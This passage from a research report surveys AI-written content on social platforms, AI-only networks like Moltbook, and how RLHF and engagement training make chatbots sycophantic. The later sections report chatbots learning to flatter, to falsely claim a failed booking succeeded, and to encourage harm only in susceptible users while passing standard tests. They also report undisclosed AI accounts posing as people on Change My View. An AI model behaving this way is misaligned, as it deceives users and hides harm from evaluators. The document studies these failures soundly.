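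At this strict 99% threshold, AI text was rare in most subreddits but more common in a few. It reached 8.5% of comments in r/teenagers in February 2023, 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience that July, but never more than 1.3% in r/politics. It was also scarce in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, where people might most want to hear from another person. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate, so the study is more reliable for comparing subreddits than for estimating the total amount of AI text.

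The peak in r/teenagers is the least convincing. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. The researchers read some of them and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers may instead have written it, since the detector measures how predictable text is, and repetition makes text predictable.

About 2% of active users posted all the detected AI text, which made up 10% to 40% of what they wrote. That looks more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than accounts run entirely by software, although a bot would show the same pattern if some of its comments escaped detection.

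Readers didn't seem to mind the AI comments. La Cava and colleagues compared votes for AI and human comments from the same community and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, and the AI comments did better in 25 of the other 26. The advantage was largest in r/relationship_advice and r/politics. In a random pair of one AI and one human comment from r/relationship_advice, the AI comment was 28 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the lower. AI comments there and in similar communities tended to express more support and appreciation, while human comments tended to express more shared experience. But AI comments were also longer, and the comparison didn't control for topic, length or the author's popularity. Some of the 26 cases also come from r/teenagers before ChatGPT, where the comments labelled as AI may not have been AI. So readers may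 like what AI writes, or they may like long, thorough answers on popular threads.

La Cava and colleagues also cite an analysis that put the AI share at about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts and roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. More recent figures also show that AI is more common in what people publish than in their replies to each other. Pangram, which sells an AI detector, collected data from users who let its browser extension scan posts as they scrolled. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, the detector flagged a quarter of posts over 250 words across five platforms, but classified 98% of Reddit replies as human-written. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) also reports that AI was more common in posts than in the replies beneath them. Paras Chopra's prediction that AI would supply the replies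 had not come true on Reddit by mid-2026.

### LinkedIn and the 90% claim

Pangram flagged 41% of long posts on LinkedIn as AI-written, the highest share of any large platform in these data. LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts Pangram scanned but nearly two-thirds of the AI content, so a LinkedIn post was about four times as likely to be AI-written as a post from the other platforms. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a rival company, scanned 43 million posts between mid-July and early December 2026 and flagged 18% overall and 42% on LinkedIn. The LinkedIn share had been about 30% in March, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

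Both companies benefit if people worry about AI text, and both get their data from people who chose to install a detector. Max Spero, who runs Pangram, told 404 Media that his figures are probably a lower bound, because these people avoid or block accounts that post AI text. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text. The two companies' figures for LinkedIn are close, which makes a large error in one detector less likely but doesn't show that other users see the same share of AI text.

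The claim that AI makes 90% of posts gives a much higher share than either figure. Miller (2026), in *90% of social media posts are now AI-generated*, credits it to the Media and Journalism Research Center, which reportedly analysed 40,000 public posts on LinkedIn and Facebook. The article, written for small-business owners, doesn't say which detector the Center used, how it chose the accounts, or whether "created using AI" included posts that a person wrote and AI tidied up. By September, Navas' Tips was repeating the number as evidence about social media in general.

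The Center's 90% figure may be true of the accounts in its sample, but other measurements make it unlikely to hold for LinkedIn and Facebook as a whole, so it isn't a usable estimate for either platform. The highest comparable LinkedIn figure comes from the detection company Originality.ai, which classed 81.2% of 5,000 posts from July 2026 as likely AI, according to AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026). If half the Center's posts came from LinkedIn and AI wrote 81.2% of those, AI must also have written 98.8% of the Facebook posts to make 90% overall. If GPTZero's 42% is right for LinkedIn, the total couldn't exceed 71% even if AI had written every Facebook post. The last figure Originality.ai published for long Facebook posts, in *Study of 8k Posts Suggests 40+% of Facebook Posts are AI-Generated*, was 41% in November 2024. That share may well have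 risen since, but it would have had to more than double to reach 98.8%.

Originality.ai's 81% is nearly twice GPTZero's figure for the same month. It covers only posts of at least 100 words on nine topics. PPC Land explains that the company counts a post as "likely AI" if it scores 0.5 or higher. The Reddit researchers required 0.99. Many of LinkedIn's AI posts probably also have a real person behind them who wants to hear from other people. For example, Originality.ai's founder, Jonathan Gillham, disclosed that the company's own article about the study had "significant AI editing". People had still managed and reviewed the analysis, and readers who wrote to him about it could presumably have got a human answer.

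### Whether people stopped asking each other

These percentages don't show whether people turned away from one another. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested this more directly by checking whether people posted fewer questions once a chatbot could answer them. They counted posts in 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, and in 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where AI is a less obvious substitute. For each group, they compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. They then looked at the difference between the two groups' changes, because anything that affected all of Reddit would affect both.

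Posts asking for information rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, though the statistical uncertainty allows for no change or a fall of up to 3.4%. Earlier studies had reported declines of about 8% on Reddit and 14 to 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions. Ibrahim and Zaki think those studies may have mistaken older trends for an effect of AI. Posts in communities built on idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year, so the drop is not clear evidence that people had switched to AI. Ibrahim and Zaki checked their own method by repeating it at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero.

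Steady totals could hide a loss of people if AI had written some of the questions, so the researchers scored 274,411 posts for signs of AI writing, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. The AI share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even an 8% decline would have taken a difference of 5.1 points, though the upper end of the uncertainty range exceeds that for three of the four AI models used to calibrate the detector. The researchers found no such extra rise in AI-written comments, but their detectors could barely recognise comments by two of the four models and may have missed some AI answers.

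This is good evidence against the simplest version of displacement, in which people who can ask a chatbot stop asking strangers. It is weaker evidence about people's habits, because the study counted posts and didn't follow individuals. Some regulars may have left for ChatGPT while newcomers took their place. The main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. By 2024–25 posts were up 24%, but Google had made a licensing deal with Reddit and changed how it answers searches, so the study doesn't attribute the rise to AI. Practical questions, such as how to fill in a tax form, are also only a small part of anyone's social life.

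The study also covered 29 communities where people seek sympathy from someone who understands, such as r/GriefSupport, which are more relevant to whether people turn to chatbots for company. Relative to the hobby communities, their posts fell by about 2% after ChatGPT's release, whereas at the earlier dates they had grown by an average of 11% a year. The yearly changes at those earlier dates ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, so the 2% fall is not clear evidence that some people had begun turning to a chatbot for sympathy.

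## Observations of social networks filled with AI accounts

Several companies have built networks where researchers can observe more directly how people react when most of the accounts around them are AI, which they can't learn by counting AI posts on Reddit or LinkedIn. On SocialAI, one person posts to an entirely AI audience. On Chirper and Moltbook, AI accounts talk to each other while people watch. Meta has put AI characters among ordinary users on Facebook and Instagram, and researchers from Zurich ran hidden AI accounts on Reddit.

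### One person among AI followers

SocialAI looks like an ordinary social network. A user chooses types of followers, such as supporters, pessimists or "haters", and writes a post. Dozens of replies from AI accounts arrive almost at once, and no other person sees the post or the replies.

Yu and colleagues first collected 883 public comments about SocialAI from social media, the App Store and news sites, leaving out those by its founder. Of these, 238 were about risks and 36 about feeling supported. The most common worry, in 86 comments, was that bots would drown out human voices online. Another 72 comments called the app's companionship an illusion, and only 15 were about people losing contact with each other in real life. Anyone could comment without having opened the app, so these figures are better evidence of its reputation than of what it is like to use.

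To study that, the team recruited 20 people through a US university and word of mouth. None had used SocialAI before. They agreed to use it every day for a week and to keep a diary of how long they spent on it, what they did there, how it made them feel and whether it affected their day.

At first many participants enjoyed the attention. One man wrote that so many AIs replied to him that he felt like a celebrity. Another, who was stressed about exams, complained to his followers and found their replies encouraging. Some replies were also useful. A participant who was thinking about his career said they made him consider job satisfaction, which he had overlooked.

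The pleasure faded as participants noticed how similar the replies were. They all arrived at the same moment, and some repeated each other word for word. One woman picked different types of follower, hoping for variety, but got much the same answers and felt she had wasted her time. A man who wanted sympathy about his PhD applications got "grand theories" instead. By the fifth day, another man felt lonelier than he would have without the app.

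| What participants wrote about | Mentions in the diaries |
|---|---|
| Feeling supported | 24 |
| Useful or thought-provoking replies | 20 |
| Feeling popular | 17 |
| Different perspectives | 14 |
| Replies too alike | 80 |
| Shallow emotional connection | 41 |
| Tiredness from too many replies | 13 |
| Pressure to respond | 7 |
| Guilt or unease about the agents | 7 |

Complaints outnumbered compliments by about two to one, and more than half of the complaints were about sameness. These are counts of mentions, however, so one annoyed participant could add several to the total. The number of replies had been part of the attraction, but it also became a chore. One participant found that answering a single bot set off several more replies. Another hated it when bots kept asking whether she had tried their suggestions, because she felt she had to come up with something worth posting.

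Yu and colleagues use the term "dictator effect" for the lopsided relationship between the user and the followers. The user decides what the followers are like and starts every conversation, while the followers can't leave or take more interest in someone else. The researchers think this rules out the give and take that a meaningful connection needs. The arrangement may appeal to people who like being in charge, but a few participants found it uncomfortable. One felt guilty that the agents kept generating replies for his amusement. Another disliked that the agents couldn't form relationships of their own.

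Many users of social media mostly read, and SocialAI suited some of them badly because it had no conversations to read except those the user had started. One participant, who described himself as a lurker on other platforms, had to be the centre of attention or do nothing.

The study has clear limits. The researchers chose newcomers so that they could observe them from first use to boredom, but this left out anyone who had kept using SocialAI because they liked it. Thirteen of the 20 participants were aged 18 to 24. All had promised to use the app daily, so some of their weariness may have come from having to post when they had nothing to say. The study had no comparison group, and plenty of ordinary apps also lose their appeal within a week. The researchers did not measure time with friends, although some participants said the experience had made them keener to socialise in the real world.

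Still, the diaries are some evidence against Paras Chopra's prediction that people with few followers would value replies from AI. The participants got as many replies as they could want, and many soon stopped caring about them. A better model could make the replies more varied, and Yu and colleagues suggest giving the agents conflicting views and letting fewer of them answer at a time. They cite a study in which women managing premenstrual syndrome engaged more deeply with a group of chatbots than with one, so a group of AIs can be helpful when it has a purpose. But more variety alone wouldn't remove the dictator effect, because the followers would still exist only to answer the user.

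### AI accounts among themselves

Some people who commented on SocialAI wanted the agents to start conversations with each other, so there would be something to browse. On Chirper, AI accounts already wrote all the posts and comments, and people could only watch. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, did the same on a far larger scale. It copies Reddit's design, with topic communities called "submolts", comment threads, and votes. Each agent has a human owner who writes its instructions. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that typically prompts them every few hours to check the site and decide whether to post.

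Within days, screenshots of agents on Moltbook discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion spread around the world. Meta announced in March that it was acquiring the site, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook up to 6 October. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. The remaining agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined each day. Most owners seem to have tried the site briefly and lost interest, much as the SocialAI participants did.

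During the first week, the agents wrote more often about themselves than about any other topic. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 106,136 English-language posts by their titles in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. About 31% were about the agents' identity and consciousness, 22% about code and keeping agents running, and 18% about cryptocurrency and trading. Greetings and community rituals made up 16%, security 8% and helping people 5%. The agents gave 305 upvotes for every downvote.

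### Whether the agents answer one another

Agents on Moltbook comment often but seldom converse. In the first week, Li and colleagues counted 496,921 comments on posts but only 19,580 replies to comments. Long exchanges remained rare later. In discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, however many agents took part.

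*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) offers the fairest comparison with people. It compares Moltbook's first six months with six months on Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun letting users create their own communities. The table gives some figures calculated from the paper's totals.

| | Moltbook, 2026 | Reddit, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 183,565 | 121,999 |
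| Comments per post | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Share of active accounts that ever commented | 25% | 41% |

A Moltbook post got nearly twice as many comments as a Reddit post, although three-quarters of the agents never commented on anything. In groups of three linked accounts, it was much more common on Moltbook for one agent to comment on posts by two others who neither responded nor interacted with each other. On Reddit, more of the groups contained two people who had commented on each other's posts. Reddit users also stayed longer. Tens of thousands of Moltbook agents were active for less than two weeks, while only hundreds lasted three months or more.

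Estimates of how often agents return each other's attention depend heavily on what counts as returning it. Li and colleagues found that 12.9% of the links between agents ran in both directions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), by a different Li, reports only 1.09% and contrasts this with 20 to 30% in typical human networks. If agent A comments on B's post and B replies underneath, the 12.9% figure counts that as contact in both directions. The 1.09% figure counts only comments on posts, so B would have to comment on one of A's posts. A contrast with human networks is meaningful only if researchers count links the same way in both, as Di Ciocco and colleagues did. The weakness of their comparison is that it uses Reddit in 2008, which was a small site from a different period of the internet.

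*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that Moltbook is a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, which looks like social media but lacks sustained exchange. Its shallow threads fit that description, but De Marzo and colleagues found that other patterns closely resemble human ones. A few posts get most of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. A platform's overall statistics could therefore look normal even if very few of its users were people.

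### Why the agents sound alike

The SocialAI participants' main complaint also applies to Moltbook. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) measured how varied the agents' writing was. They used a language model to convert each post or comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance between the lists. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and posts by two random Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Within one week, a single Reddit user's texts were 0.79 apart on average, so most people wrote about many different things, but an agent's texts were only 0.49 apart.

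The agents also became more repetitive. Over their first four weeks, the distance between an agent's own texts shrank by about 0.013 a week, while Reddit users showed no such decline. Of the agents that lasted at least four weeks, 65% became less varied, but the trend was statistically significant for only 13%. The measure is also affected by subject and length, so agents that mostly discuss being agents will score lower than people who discuss a range of subjects, even if the agents have plenty of ideas about their one subject.

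The same problem appeared on two very different platforms, so SocialAI's design is less likely to have been the only cause. If AI replies tend to sound alike wherever they appear, people on a mixed network might tire of them too, or they might scroll past them to find the human replies, if they can tell them apart.

### How much people steer the agents

Moltbook had far more registered agents than people controlling them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Only about 12% of the registered agents ever posted or commented in the data De Marzo and colleagues collected. An early security flaw also let people post directly as any agent, so people may have written some of the supposed AI conversation.

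Li tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person's prompts will make the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, give or take an hour, scores around 0.25. If its owner makes it post three times in one evening and then forgets it for two days, the score rises above 1.

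Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in Li's data had posted often enough for Li to classify them. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. The remaining 30% were in between.

A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook in early February let Li check the method, because agents had to log in again afterwards. Agents with attentive owners should have returned first, and 88% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. But timing can also be irregular because an owner turns off the computer at night, for example. Irregular timing also had no significant association with two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account. The 55% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of agents that people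 were nudging, and it doesn't mean that people wrote 55% of the posts.

The method is more persuasive about the stories that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six of them, including the religion, the talk of consciousness and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. The religion's founding post came from an agent with irregular timing and advertised 63 vacant "Prophet seats". The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions. Li also found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, nearly all on 5 February. These accounts often commented on the same post within seconds of each other, so one person probably ran them with a script.

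Owners also report steering their agents a good deal. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's setup, and about half had given it material of their own. One said he had given his agent "a library card" by discussing books with it at length. Another used his agent mainly for promotion and noticed the same few agents talking to each other. The survey left out owners of ordinary agents, who may steer them less.

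For some owners, Moltbook may have been an indirect way to socialise with other people. Twenty-two of the 53 owners surveyed gave interaction or taking part in a community as a reason for keeping their agent there, but they weren't asked whether they meant a community of agents or of owners.

### What an AI-only network can reveal about a mixed one

AI accounts can fill a platform with activity but little conversation, as they did on Moltbook. The 19.6 million comments there increased AI's share of online posts, but hardly any replaced something a person would have written to a friend.

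Moltbook can't show whether people would write less if agents joined their conversations. Unlike people, agents don't have to divide limited free time between friends and strangers, and they lose nothing if nobody answers. People might also draw the agents into longer exchanges by asking them questions or disagreeing with them. Li and colleagues regard SocialAI and Moltbook as opposite extremes, because SocialAI's agents exist to serve a person while Moltbook's interact only with other agents. Most predictions about social media concern networks between these extremes.

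Some evidence suggests that human involvement changes how agents behave. When a Moltbook community had more agents with unusually varied and distinctive output, the other agents there also wrote slightly more varied posts. Variety rose by only about 1.2% when the share of such agents rose from 2.5% to 6%, and something else may have caused both increases. Lai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shiiku and others with 879 people and 996 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI-only networks started out creative but became less diverse over time, while mixed networks of people and AI stayed creative and were the most diverse of all. A mixed network may therefore become less uniform than Moltbook.

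### AI characters among people

Meta has openly mixed AI accounts with human ones. In 2023 it gave AI characters their own profiles on Facebook and Instagram, some with celebrities' faces, and it dropped the celebrity versions the following year. At the end of 2024 a Meta executive told the Financial Times that he expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Users then went looking for the remaining characters, and many objected to "Liv", whose profile presented it as a Black queer mother of two. Meta deleted the profiles in January 2025.

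Meta continued to offer characters that people could message privately, and Reuters later linked one of them to a user's death. The reaction to Meta's characters is weak evidence about whether people would accept AI accounts in their feeds, because there were few characters and people objected partly to a company inventing a minority identity. But it suggests that people may more readily tolerate a character they have chosen to talk to than one that appears uninvited among their friends.

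Feeds of AI-generated video faced less of this problem, since viewers chose to open them. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI each launched one in August or September 2025. OpenAI's app, Sora, passed a million downloads in less than five days. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that its downloads then fell by 32% in December and by 45% in January, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Download figures do not measure how long existing users stayed, but a company would be unlikely to close a social app that was retaining its users well.

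Sora also didn't entirely replace human company. People wrote the prompts and could put their friends in the videos with permission. Two friends who made videos of each other riding a dinosaur were, in a way, spending time together, even though AI had produced everything they saw.

### Hidden AI participants

Researchers from Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum Change My View over about four months to test whether AI could change people's minds outside a laboratory. The accounts posed as people, and the forum's users did not know about them, so they had no chance to object. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view, which gave the researchers a way to measure success. For some comments, the researchers also had an AI model guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and tailored the argument to those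 guesses.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. This doesn't show that AI argues several times better than a person who is trying hard, because the AI accounts produced a full argument every time, while some human commenters write only a quick line. A delta also records what someone was willing to say in public that day, and the change of mind may not last.

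When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the outcry was mainly about the deception. Members hadn't agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed experiences that gave their arguments extra weight, including one that posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Many other researchers disagreed, partly because AI's persuasiveness can be tested on people who have consented. The University of Zurich formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

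According to the draft, members never voiced a suspicion that the accounts were AI, which matters more for human contact than the persuasion figures do. To award a delta, a member has to write a reply explaining what changed their mind. People wrote such replies to AI accounts more than a hundred times, presumably believing they had found someone who understood their point. In such cases, AI can take attention that would otherwise have gone to another person, even though nobody decided they preferred AI. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened, because they had no comparable threads without AI in which to count people's replies to each other.

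### Do people write more or less when AI joins in?

A randomised trial could answer this by adding clearly labelled AI participants to some discussion groups and not others, and counting what the people write to one another. The experiment by Shiiku and others mixed people with AI, but its main results were about creativity and diversity, not how much people talked.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Anders Møller and colleagues put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five and gave some groups AI tools, such as one that suggested replies and another that commented on people's drafts. Some of the tools led people to take part more and write more, but participants also found the discussions lower in quality and less authentic.

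These tools helped people talk to each other, but people can also talk to an AI participant instead of to each other. In a group of five people, an agent might ask a good question that gets two quiet members talking. It might just as easily answer every post so quickly and thoroughly that nobody else feels the need to reply.

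## Tests of how training and product design make AI agreeable

Chatbots often take the user's side, which makes them more tempting company than an AI that argues. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models endorsed people's actions more often than human advisers did. Much of this agreeableness comes from how companies train chatbots and design the products around them, so it is not a fixed property of AI. The prediction that people will prefer AI because it rarely disagrees therefore depends partly on which behaviour companies reward.

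### How a slight preference grows

A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably give helpful answers. Companies therefore train it further, often with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Next, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those choices by giving each reply a score. Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

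The reward model usually relies on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points gives 88%. The reward model learns from people's choices but not from their reasons. If a rater picks a reply because it called her business plan brilliant, the score for that kind of praise goes up, just as the score for accuracy goes up when she picks a reply for being right.

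Training the chatbot on these scores can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect for an idealised form of the training. If all flattering replies have one score and all honest replies have another, their result simplifies to:

new odds of flattery = old odds of flattery × e^(pressure × (score of flattery − score of honesty))

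The odds are the number of flattering replies for each honest one. The pressure is how strongly training favours high scores over keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and raters choose a flattering reply over an equally good honest one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering reply only 0.2 points higher. The table shows how the rate of flattery changes as training optimizes harder for reward, both in this case and if raters chose the flattering reply 45% of the time.

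| Pressure | Flattering replies if raters choose flattery 55% of the time | Flattering replies if they choose it 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

The raters in this example prefer flattery only slightly, but training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that flatters people almost all the time. If the raters slightly preferred answers without flattery, the same training would almost eliminate it.

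The result also depends on how often the chatbot flattered to begin with. One that started at 1% of its replies would reach only 7% at a pressure of 10. Flattering replies can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than honest ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply in each of nine pairs, but 99% reject it in a tenth because it is grotesque. The flattering replies then score lower on average, because the large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow wins in the other nine.

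### Whether raters really prefer agreement

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of existing ratings, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this was still true after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

They also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies that went along with the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The reward models usually scored corrections higher, but they rewarded agreement often enough to train a chatbot to go along with users' mistakes.

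To test whether these scores affect behaviour, the researchers had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates rose, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's biases can affect how sycophantic a chatbot's replies are, although companies' own reward models may have different biases.

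Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake. If so, the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since people rarely ask questions based on beliefs they reject. Shapira and colleagues offer this as an untested conjecture. It would apply to a chatbot's thumbs-up button, which users press to rate replies to their own messages.

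### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI made more use of that button when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

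A hypothetical example shows how adding users' ratings to the training signal could make a model flattering. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest reply still leads by 0.06 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02. This modest change makes training favour flattery, and training can then enlarge even a tiny lead.

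OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

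The trial may well have accurately measured what people liked, but it could not show why they liked it or whether they would be glad of the advice a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user whose chatbot supports her plan to quit her job will probably press thumbs-up that evening, and she is unlikely to change the rating if she later runs out of money.

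OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems of personality and behaviour, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to testers' judgement and publish known limitations. OpenAI made these promises within a week of the withdrawal, so they show what it intended but not how well the new checks work.

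### Training a companion for longer conversations

The company behind the companion app Chai had gone further two years earlier by making engagement the explicit aim. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on signs of user interest. One version counted a reply as a success if the user wrote anything back. Others used star ratings or whether the user asked for a different reply.

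The team left the chatbot itself unchanged, but had it write several replies to each message, four in the first tests, and showed the user the one with the highest score. This selection can quickly amplify a preference. If 20% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and the reward model always scores those higher, by any margin, the user will see a flattering reply 59% of the time, because that is how often at least one of four candidates will be flattering.

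Conversations were up to 70% longer with the reward model than with the same chatbot without it. In comparisons with at least 10,000 new users per group, the share still using the app later was also more than 30% higher with the reward model. This is a relative increase, so if 10 of every 100 users would otherwise have stayed, about 13 did. The groups were large and used the app at the same time, so the reward model is the likely cause.

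Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot became more sycophantic, so the study doesn't show that it did. People also keep talking to characters that are funny, mysterious or rude. The team assumed that people write more when they are enjoying themselves, but users sometimes reply when they are uncomfortable, for example by typing "that's a little creepy".

### Learning which users to flatter

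*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen if a company repeatedly trained a chatbot on its users' ratings. The researchers used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

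In one setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that offered it. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through.

Unsurprisingly, a chatbot learns bad behaviour when every user rewards it. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were susceptible. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement to do harmful things. The other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to give most users sensible advice but to encourage the susceptible users to do harmful things.

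This happens because a chatbot pleases the most users when it can tell the two groups apart. Among 1,000 users, one that always gives sensible advice pleases 980, one that always encourages harm pleases 20, and one that adapts its advice to each group pleases all 1,000. The descriptions made the groups easier to tell apart, but the researchers report that the result didn't depend on telling the chatbot that anyone was gullible.

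Ordinary tests mostly failed to detect the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved its scores without doing much to stop the harmful replies. When the researchers used another model to filter out bad conversations from the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking at all, in one case by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

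The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a chatbot's average behaviour can look fine while it treats a small group of users much worse. People with few friends might be such a group, if they rate an AI's reassurance more highly than other users do. But the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm, so it can't show how many users of a real chatbot are susceptible or how often a company's training would go wrong in this way.

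### Training on an audience

Audience ratings can distort what a model writes even when nobody asks it for advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a simulated audience with 20 different personalities compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of the messages.

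With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 189%, though about 95 of every 100 posts still contained none. The false claims could be small. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave a death toll of 80 when the news story said at least 78.

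Llama also became better at winning over the audience, but disinformation in its posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Overall, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou examined. The tasks included an instruction to stay truthful, but it wasn't enough to prevent these increases.

El and Zou checked the result with real people only for sales pitches. Readers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The disinformation figures depend on simulated readers and an AI judge. Still, the experiment is relevant to David Krueger's forecast that platforms will replace popular creators with AI. A platform that trained its AI only on what holds an audience might make its feed more entertaining but less accurate.

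### What happens when a chatbot sounds warmer

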